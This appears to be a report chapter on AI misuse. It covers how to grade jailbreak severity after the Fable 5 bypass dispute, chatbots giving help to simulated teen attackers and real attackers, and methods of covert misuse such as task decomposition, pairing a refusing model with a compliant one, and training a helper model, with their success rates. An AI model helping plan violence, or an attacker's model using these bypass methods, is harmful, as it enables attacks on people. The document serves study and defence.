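GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a case that fits the same pattern. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker reportedly used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack with stolen passwords. The targeted devices had weak passwords and no second login check, weaknesses that security teams have warned about for years. The attacker needed no secret knowledge but had to apply familiar methods to many targets. It is unknown whether the same person could have done this with older tools, because a real incident has no control group either.

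## How should the severity of a bypass be scored?

In June 2026, the US government restricted a commercial AI model because researchers had got past its filters. The developer replied that the bypass was minor, and there was no agreed scale to settle the argument.

The model was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable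 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Fable 5 can use tools in Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork. But the disputed output was a list of flaws and a piece of code, and a text-only model could write both if someone pasted in the software to be examined. Tools would mainly help by letting the model run the code and correct it.

### What the two sides said about Fable 5

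In its defence, Anthropic argued that the bypass gave nobody a new capability. It tested less capable models and found that several, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bug bounty programmes, had reviewed parts of the Amazon report. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* names her among those who considered this ordinary defensive work. The argument is that defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, and often write a small exploit to prove a flaw is real.

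The government's public explanation was brief. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access. At the time, Anthropic called the bypass "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and objected that it had received only "verbal evidence". When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He did not say in that statement how serious the bypass had been. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc,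 transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything the government has published, but it leaves two doubts. A model can find a flaw much more easily if the tester already knows where it is, and Anthropic's post does not describe how it set up the comparison. The exploit code is also hard to call routine. Anthropic lists exploit development among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block, as "high-risk dual use" alongside breaking into systems and stealing passwords. Defenders do write exploits, so the code can be both routine and high-risk. But the filter missed something it was meant to block, and the case for calling that failure minor depends almost entirely on the claim that weaker models could do the same.

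### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading bypasses in cybersecurity, which it had been discussing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none or "informational" (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the bypass on four axes:

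| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | Existing tools can do the same, or an expert must pick the few correct outputs from many wrong ones |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | Many | A single vulnerability, which scores 0 |
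| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | One prompt, on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It is already public, or might as well be | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

Capability gain is another name for uplift, measured against existing tools. It concerns skill in hacking, whereas ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A bypass could therefore help expert hackers a great deal but be so awkward to use that it requires extensive practice with chatbots.

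The grader then works through these steps:

1. Score capability gain. If it is zero, stop and record CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes.
3. Add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level.
4. Decide whether to raise the level. Nobody may lower it.

Anthropic gives several possible reasons to raise a bypass's severity level. A narrow and unreliable technique might still have produced one catastrophic output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The developer might have no quick fix, or the bypass might be much worse when combined with another open finding.

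Some bypasses are hard to score even with these definitions. CNAS reports, citing the Fable 5 model card, that the UK AI Security Institute developed a bypass for single-message conversations with the model within hours and extended it to longer tasks with tools within days. That is far less than months of specialist work, but the institute has some of the best bypass researchers, and a criminal group might need much longer. The discoverability score therefore depends on which attacker the grader has in mind.

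### Scoring Log4Shell and the Amazon finding

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of Java programs. It let an attacker run code on a server by getting the server to log a short piece of text. Security teams around the world rushed to patch it in December 2021.

Anthropic imagines someone bypassing a model's filters to find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 and again today, with essentially the same output each time. It assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, so that bypass scores above zero on capability gain and gets a level above CJS-0. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the result is CJS-0.

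The 2021 case also shows why scorers need the option of raising a level. If the technique had worked only on Log4Shell and its finder had kept it confidential, it would have scored 0 for breadth and 0 for discoverability. Even with top marks on the other two axes, its total would have been half the maximum, assuming each axis runs from 0 to 4. Yet an attacker with that one output could have broken into a large share of the world's servers.

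In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. If those tests were sound, the Amazon finding involves no capability gain, which is enough to score the bypass CJS-0. Anthropic had already placed it in its mildest category before publishing the scale.

If Fable 5 found the flaws somewhat faster or with fewer false alarms than the other models, a grader might score the capability gain 1 instead of 0, and the other axes would then count. The technique revealed several vulnerabilities, so breadth might be 2. Ease might be 3 if the technique was easy to use, and discoverability would be 0 if the researchers kept it to themselves. The total would then be 6 out of a possible 16, compared with 0 if there was no capability gain. If the technique were also public, the total would be 10. The result depends mostly on whether the capability gain is scored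 0 or 1, which the two sides couldn't establish in June.

A grader also needs time to make that comparison. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence, but the government imposed the controls three days after the model's release. If the scale had existed then, officials could have used it to decide which tests to ask for, but they couldn't have assigned a reliable level that day. An emergency version would need a provisional rating based on what is known, with a deadline for testing other models.

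### How CVSS scores a software flaw

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, maintains CVSS. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. To judge how easy a flaw is to exploit, an analyst considers, for instance, whether the attacker can work over the internet, needs an account, or has to trick a user into clicking something.

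CVSS rates a flaw itself, while CJS rates what a bypass adds to the means an attacker already has, so the two apply very differently to Log4Shell. Its CVSS base score was 10 in 2021 and is still 10, because the flaw would do the same damage to any unpatched server.

CVSS works badly for a text-only bypass for the same reason as STRIDE. If someone gets the pharmacy's chatbot to explain how to sedate a person secretly, no system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the base score is 0. A pasted page that leaks a customer's conversation through an image would get a positive score, and CVSS suits that case reasonably well. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, makes a similar distinction. It recommends CVSS for many technical AI flaws, but recommends scoring harmful output by the product, its users and the worst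 likely outcome. It also warns against scoring a bypass higher for being clever. CJS follows that advice, since a bypass that takes great skill to use gets a lower score for ease.

Security teams need scores because they can't fix every flaw at once, and the same will be true of bypasses. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. But over two decades of CVSS, many organisations have misused its single score by patching whichever flaws scored highest, whether or not attackers were exploiting them or could reach them. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random, and reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal patching deadlines on CVSS. The agency now uses a decision tree whose factors include whether attackers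 are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

CJS has no equivalent for exploitation in progress, although a grader may raise the level. It also ignores where the model is installed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same bypass has different consequences in a customer service chatbot than in a model with access to a company's servers. This omission matters less for a text-only model because it produces only text wherever it runs, though it still matters who reads the answer.

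### Proposals from CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum

CNAS proposed four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Two of them, universality and diffusion, roughly match breadth and discoverability in CJS. The third, "unlocks", measures how dangerous the released content is, with a low rating for anything already available. The fourth, "depth", has no counterpart in CJS. It measures whether the bypass works for one message, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out with tools. Only the first two levels apply to a text-only model, so depth would help an analyst decide whether a bypass reported in an agent also matters for a plain chatbot.

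CNAS would also give the job of scoring to the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each bypass, test it on models across the industry and rate it. The response would depend on the rating, and could be a patch, an identity check for users or, at the highest rating, a shutdown. If a bypass made cyberattacks easier for many people, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

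In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, as the Forum's membership would suggest. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six member firms were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of which had already been working on Anthropic's draft. The Forum's proposal therefore extends the idea to OpenAI and Meta, and makes it less likely that each large American developer will publish a different scale.

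Meserole's list did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to bypass in FAR.AI's July tests, so a standard that binds only the Forum's members would miss some of the models that are easiest to bypass. OWASP, which publishes the top ten list of risks, is developing AIVSS, a broader scale for all kinds of AI vulnerabilities, and anyone could apply it to any company's model. Resilient Cyber considers OWASP the most natural organization to host a common standard, though Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS.

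### Can the four scores be added?

The scores on each axis are ordinal, which means that they put bypasses in order but don't measure the distance between them. A 4 for capability gain is worse than a 2, but nothing in the definitions makes it twice as bad. Adding the axes also assumes that one point of discoverability is worth the same as one point of capability gain. Two invented bypasses show the difficulty:

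| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Bypass B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Bypass A helps expert hackers do something with severe consequences, but it is awkward to use and only one trusted researcher knows it. Bypass B is on a public forum, is easy to use and helps a little with several minor tasks. B's total score is 10 and A's is 6, so B ranks as clearly worse. If someone leaked A, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 4 and the two totals would tie at 10, but most security officials would worry more about A.

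There is a sensible way to defend addition. If risk is the product of four quantities, its logarithm is a sum:

log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

Adding scores works if each point, on every axis, multiplies the risk by the same factor. This fits Anthropic's intention that the levels should rise exponentially. If the factor were 3, B would be 3^4 = 81 times as serious as A before the leak. That might be right if thousands of people were using B and nobody could use A. But the axes are defined in words, and nobody has measured whether moving from "many retries" to "one prompt" increases the harm by the same factor as moving from novice help to expert help.

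The same formula justifies stopping when capability gain scores 0, because a product is zero if any factor is zero. For the same reason, it doesn't justify continuing when breadth or discoverability scores 0. If the scores are read as logarithms, a 0 for either of those has to mean "the smallest amount", whereas a 0 for capability gain means "none at all".

Earlier versions of CVSS, which used a formula with fixed weights, had a similar problem. For version 4.0, FIRST sorted the possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups, and derived the scores from their judgements. The designers of a bypass scale could do the same by having specialists rank a few dozen realistic cases from least to most serious, then choosing weights or decision rules that reproduce the ranking. Until someone does this, a report that gives all four scores is more informative than one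 that gives only the level.

### When the baseline moves

A moving baseline makes sense for Log4Shell. Server operators now have scanners and patches for it, so attackers who use a model to find the flaw learn nothing that defenders don't already know.

The Amazon finding would score zero for another reason: other AI models could do the same. CJS measures what one bypass adds, so it doesn't count a risk that all the models share. The score would be zero even if nobody had fixed the vulnerabilities.

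The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the same dilemma for whole models. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but could hold back a careful developer while others release similar models with weaker safeguards. A baseline that moves with the market avoids this, but allows "risk creep", in which each release adds little risk over the one before but the total keeps rising. The Forum called this an open question.

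A partial remedy is to record two scores for capability gain, one against everything available today and one against the tools available on a fixed date, such as before the current generation of models. Developers could use the first to decide how urgently to fix their own filters, while governments could use the second to see how far capabilities across the whole market have advanced since that date. A large gap between the scores would be a warning if five chatbots can find an unpatched flaw, but harmless for Log4Shell, where a note could explain that a patch exists.

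Anthropic also uses the moving baseline to decide what its filters should block. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, and to be more lenient about those the other models would find. As competitors' models improve, more of the same requests fall into the lenient category.

### Who does the grading

Anthropic ran the tests behind its conclusion that the Amazon bypass was minor, and it had an interest in reaching that conclusion because its product was off the market. It wrote in its post that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but that judgement does not confirm the comparison with weaker models. The government never published the evidence behind its decision, and outsiders could not check either side's claims.

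The rule against lowering a score is meant to limit this kind of bias. Once the total gives CJS-3, a company can't decide that the bypass is CJS-1. But the rule applies only after the axes have been scored, and the scoring takes judgement too. The rule gives the least protection when capability gain is scored, which is the most important step, because a company that wants a low level can argue that the gain is zero, and the calculation ends there.

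Severity also affects how fast a company responds. For the most severe bypasses, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes "upon confirmation of severity", so the fixes wait until Anthropic agrees with the reporter about severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which has many contacts among developers, finds that companies contest severity and decide by themselves when to release fixes.

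An outside body, such as a government agency (as CNAS proposes) or a standards group, could take over the grading. It would need access to several companies' models, including versions with their filters off, to score capability gain independently. An easier first step would be to measure how well graders agree, by having graders from the developer, a competitor, a government institute and a university score the same 30 written cases and comparing their scores on each axis. If the developer's graders consistently gave lower scores for capability gain, that would be good evidence of bias. If all the graders disagreed with one another, the scale would need rewording before anyone based a shutdown on it.

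### Beyond cybersecurity

Anthropic wrote the scale for hacking, and several of its assumptions fail elsewhere. The highest score for capability gain goes to output that experts would find useful, which is reasonable in cybersecurity because free tools already give beginners a lot of help. In biology, the greater worry may be a bypass that gets many more beginners through the early steps, even if it teaches experts nothing. Most biological and physical harms also have no equivalent of a software patch, so a public technique may stay dangerous for much longer.

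Some answers are harmful even though they give the reader no new capability. Suppose a customer in distress gets past the pharmacy chatbot's instructions, and it encourages them to take an overdose. The customer may die, but they have learned nothing that isn't on the packet, so a score based on capability gain would rate the bypass "informational". For cases like this, an analyst should score how vulnerable the likely reader is, how bad the outcome could be and how often the answer appears.

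The pharmacy chain could keep the parts of the scale that still apply by recording, for each bypass report, how many restricted questions the technique works on, how many attempts it takes, whether it is public, and the worst plausible result for a customer or someone else. A public technique that works every time might still need no action if it only makes the chatbot talk like a pirate. One that produces wrong doses for children should go to the top of the list, even if it works on a single medicine.

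### The safety margin and what it costs

Many security requests could come from either a defender or an attacker, so the developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

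Someone who gets a request inside the margin past the filter obtains something the developer considers low-risk. Anthropic contrasts this with narrow harmful bypasses, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and with universal ones. Simply counting bypasses would penalise cautious developers, because a wider margin blocks more harmless requests and gives testers more ways to "succeed". Scoring capability gain corrects for this, but a developer can still dismiss an awkward finding by declaring that it fell inside the margin.

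An invented example shows why a wide margin costs so much. Suppose a model receives a million security requests, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests blocked | 95% | 99% |
| Harmful requests that get through | 50 | 10 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 999 | 9,990 |

The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 225 for each extra harmful request stopped. This ratio would be high even for a very good classifier, because harmless requests are so much more common. Whether the extra blocking is justified depends on what the 40 requests would have led to. It would easily be justified if one of them would have led to a power grid being shut down, but not if all 40 people could have got the same answer from another model.

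Anthropic widened the blocking again to end the suspension. Its new classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop expects the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Resilient Cyber's writer ran into the filter when he used Fable 5 to find recent research on bypasses while working on his article.

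When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. This reduces the margin's burden on defenders, who still get an answer from a capable model. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. If Anthropic was right that the bypass added nothing, blocking it probably took little away from attackers, and the new classifier's main effect was to get the model back on sale, with some inconvenience to programmers.

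Tests of filters should measure wrongful refusals as well as bypasses, since a model that refused everything would never be bypassed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that does this. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals withstand common bypass techniques, and measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Two models could still get the same overall score if one refused too much and the other too little, so a buyer also needs the separate results.

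For the pharmacy, a wrongful refusal can cause harm. If the chain blocks every message that mentions an overdose, it will also block a mother whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets. She needs the number for poison control and an instruction to call it now, so the filter should return that message instead of a refusal.

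## Can a model be misused without bypassing its filters?

GAO's investigators used bypass techniques to get their attack plans, but some harmful projects need only answers that a chatbot gives without any bypass. A filter may allow such an answer because the request looks ordinary, or because the worrying part is in something the filter doesn't check, such as an earlier message or another account.

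### A test with simulated teenagers

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, and CNN tested how ten popular chatbots respond to teenagers who seem to be planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Their prompts included clues to the user's intentions, such as racist remarks or interest in a past killer. According to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*, the researchers gradually steered the conversations from grievance and distress towards practical planning.

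CCDH published the results in March 2026. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most cases, and only Claude regularly tried to talk the user out of violence, doing so in 76% of its responses. Overall, the ten chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time.

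Some of this help would have been ordinary in another conversation. For example, ChatGPT supplied maps of a high school campus, which a new pupil might also want, but the answer was unacceptable because of what the user had already said. A text-only model could not have looked up a current map or nearby shops, so it would probably have given usable help less often.

Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that ChatGPT helped in 61% of cases. OpenAI called the research methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards, but the newspaper quotes no specific criticism from the company. Google replied that the testers had used an older model that no longer powered Gemini. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* also found the results limited in scope and statistical rigour.

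Eighteen scenarios written by campaigners can't show how often real users get this kind of help. The published results also include no comparison with a search engine, so they don't measure uplift. But the testers made the users' intentions fairly plain, and someone who hid theirs would probably have got at least as much help.

### What attackers got from chatbots

In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) uses the case to show how misuse can escape a filter. The man's questions to ChatGPT included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which many people ask before a holiday, but he did not ask directly how to build a bomb. Reports of the case describe no filter bypass. ChatGPT gave him separate pieces of information, at least some of which he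 could have found with a search engine.

A chatbot can also help an attacker with writing. Security Management reports that a 16-year-old in Finland spent months using one to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Editing is a routine request, but a manifesto that announces an attack should be easier for a filter to recognise than a question about fireworks.

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia is harder to classify because the shooter may have used both ordinary answers and a filter bypass. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school. More than thirty lawsuits against OpenAI followed, and new filings in December quoted her conversations with ChatGPT. According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that she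 asked more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying her guns, and that ChatGPT treated them as routine. They also allege that ChatGPT helped her get around its filters.

CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) describes another part of the filings, in which she used ChatGPT to play out the attack as a scenario dozens of times. Writers also ask for violent scenes, so a filter that blocked every such scene would block a lot of fiction. Repeated requests from someone who also asks about modifying real guns are much more worrying than a request for a single scene.

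No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing users' First Amendment right to receive information and ideas. The conversations may show what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't show whether she would have carried out the attack without it.

### Propaganda that needed an editor

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the campaigns "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

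The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also ran a fake research centre in Latin America, but its unwitting local employees appear to have produced much of its research themselves. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials.

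In their most far-reaching operation, the Russians said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a divisive nationalist leader. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI learned of the operation from a report the operators had written with ChatGPT, so their use of the model for office work helped expose them. OpenAI also found that they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused, which is a reason to doubt their other claims.

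The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. They published almost 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got little attention. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's judgement that both operations closely resembled those "of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. But Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT gave the Iranians prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder to produce a few years ago.

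Both judgements can be right, because the model's value depends on what the operators lacked. The Russians could already recruit staff and stage events, while the Iranians needed convincing English. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either group had to bypass a content filter to edit an article or write a report. Both did use VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around a separate block on access to ChatGPT from their countries.

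| Case | Filter bypass | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 2025 | None reported | Separate pieces of information |
| Finland, 2025 | None reported | Help with a manifesto and a plan |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Alleged, alongside answers given as routine | Allegedly information about weapons, and scenes resembling the attack |
| Russian campaign, 2026 | None reported | Internal reports, and some fake documents and scripts |
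| Iranian campaign, 2026 | None reported | Better English, pitches to editors, comments |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another case, in which accounts linked to a network of probably fake social media profiles asked for comments and images criticising US tariffs. Many people criticise tariffs, so the text alone could not reveal the deception, which lay in who appeared to be posting the criticism.

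### How much better wording helps a scammer

Fraud is an especially good example of misuse that doesn't require bypassing a filter, because a scammer's messages can be harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. In one network, they replied to American doctors' social media posts with friendly remarks about golf.

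Fredrik Heiding and colleagues measured the effect of AI-written messages in a controlled 2024 study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They divided 101 people into four groups, sent each group a different kind of phishing email and counted how many clicked the link.

| Kind of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
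| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 42-point gap between the AI's emails and the generic ones. The tie with human experts is much less certain, because that comparison has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. The study also doesn't separate the effect of good writing from that of personal detail. The researchers' software gathered information about each recipient before writing. A text-only model can't do that, so a fraudster using one would have to find the details and paste them in.

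A skilled fraudster may therefore gain little except lower costs, but someone who could previously write only a generic email might gain much more. Either way, an email that asks a colleague to look at a document reads the same whether the link is safe or malicious.

### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Some attackers use decomposition, splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The model receives only these parts, possibly in separate conversations.

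Brown and colleagues describe a real fraud in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities used language models at each step of recruitment, for cover letters and interview answers. An honest applicant might make any of these requests, and the fraud lay in using all the answers to support an invented person.

The attacker's skill limits this kind of misuse. The attacker has to know how to divide the task and what to do with the pieces, and a beginner may know neither. The attacker also has to notice when an answer is wrong. But another model can do some of this work, including one without filters that runs on the attacker's own computer.

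### Two models that were safe separately

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tests what happens when an attacker combines a strong model that reliably refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that will do almost anything. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part, which the strong model can do, and an easy harmful part, which the weak model can do. The strong model therefore never has to produce anything it should refuse.

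One of the paper's tests used 300 programming tasks in which the attacker wanted working software with a deliberate security flaw. The strong models nearly always refused direct requests for this. The weak models usually complied but often wrote code that didn't work. The table compares each weak model's better result on its own with its result when combined with Claude 3 Opus, which never succeeded alone.

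| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 points |

The 70B result, which people usually quote, is the largest of five gains that vary widely, and the smallest two are 4 and 6 points. To check whether splitting the task was enough by itself, Jones and colleagues also had single models do both parts. This rarely helped, so most of the gain came from using two models with different strengths.

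GPT-4 graded the code and another model wrote the tasks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but grading errors can't easily explain the larger gaps. In further tests, the weak model proposed related harmless tasks for the strong one. Combinations of models also did better than single models at producing hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

All these models are now obsolete. Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow as both kinds of model improved, and their results generally support this for the total success rate. The strong model's relative contribution may not grow, however. Mixtral alone already succeeded in a quarter of cases, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised that rate only slightly. As open models improve, an attacker may need a commercial model for fewer parts of a task, and perhaps for none.

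A developer can't measure this risk by testing only its own model. It could prevent every harmful output and still have supplied the difficult part of someone's harmful project. Whether the model should refuse to help with that part is a separate question, since most people who ask for secure code intend to use it as it is.

### Counting information across answers

If no single answer is harmful, an analyst needs a way to measure what the answers reveal together. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2024), David Glukhov and colleagues propose measuring how much a set of answers changes an attacker's beliefs about a question the model would refuse to answer. They call this impermissible information leakage.

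Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is

log₂(N) bits

Suppose a museum visitor wants to know which of 16 storerooms holds a painting, and the museum's chatbot is not supposed to reveal which one. The visitor's uncertainty is log₂(16) = 4 bits. The visitor asks whether the painting is on the ground floor, and the answer rules out half of the rooms, leaving 3 bits. Three more questions, about humidity, lift access and opening hours, could each halve the list again. The visitor would then know the room, even though no answer named it.

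A filter that permits any answer revealing up to 1 bit would permit all four. To protect the secret, it would have to remember what it had already revealed and limit the total. Glukhov and colleagues show that such a limit also withholds information from people who ask for good reasons, so the museum chatbot would eventually have to stop telling visitors where the lifts are.

The measure is more useful for thinking about the problem than for running a chatbot, because it requires a list of secrets and an estimate of what the attacker already knew. Real questions seldom have 16 equally likely answers, and a provider can't know what a user has already read. An evaluator can avoid part of this difficulty by using questions with known answers, as Brown and colleagues did.

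### A benchmark for covert misuse

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that would show whether decomposition gives an attacker anything new. Each question had to be too hard for a weak model, make a well-protected model refuse, and be answerable by a strong model that didn't refuse. Only about 1% of the 4,800 candidates they generated passed the filtering. The main test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question and assembled the final answer, with up to twelve calls to the strong model.

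| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Best conventional bypass | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Decomposition clearly beat the conventional bypasses on GPT-5 and o3. On the other five models, it did about as well or somewhat worse. Its advantage was greatest on GPT-5, which refused most consistently and resisted the other bypasses best. An attacker has little reason to split up a question that the model will answer anyway, and when Brown and colleagues tried decomposition on such questions, it made the results worse.

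The filters still had some effect, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller, supposedly harmless questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%. Better filters might stop more of these questions, but they would then also refuse more students who ask similar ones.

The percentages overstate what an attacker would learn. If each question had four options, random guessing would get about 25% right. Choosing from a list is also much easier than working out an answer without one, and the laboratory trials with novices showed that a correct answer may not be enough to complete the practical work. The researchers treated an answer as correct when several strong models agreed on it, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

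### Training another model on harmless answers

An attacker can also use a safeguarded model's answers to train a different model. The second model keeps what it learned, so the safeguarded model's provider can't undo the training by closing the attacker's account.

Brown and colleagues tested a limited version of this. For the "improved" decomposition in the table, they trained a Qwen model on 700 examples from o3-mini of how to break up ordinary exam questions. The examples were harmless, so producing them would not trigger o3-mini's refusals. The trained model was also better at splitting the dangerous questions. Compared with the untrained version, success rose from 52.0% to 68.8% on o3 and from 45.3% to 50.6% on GPT-5, but fell slightly on o3-mini.

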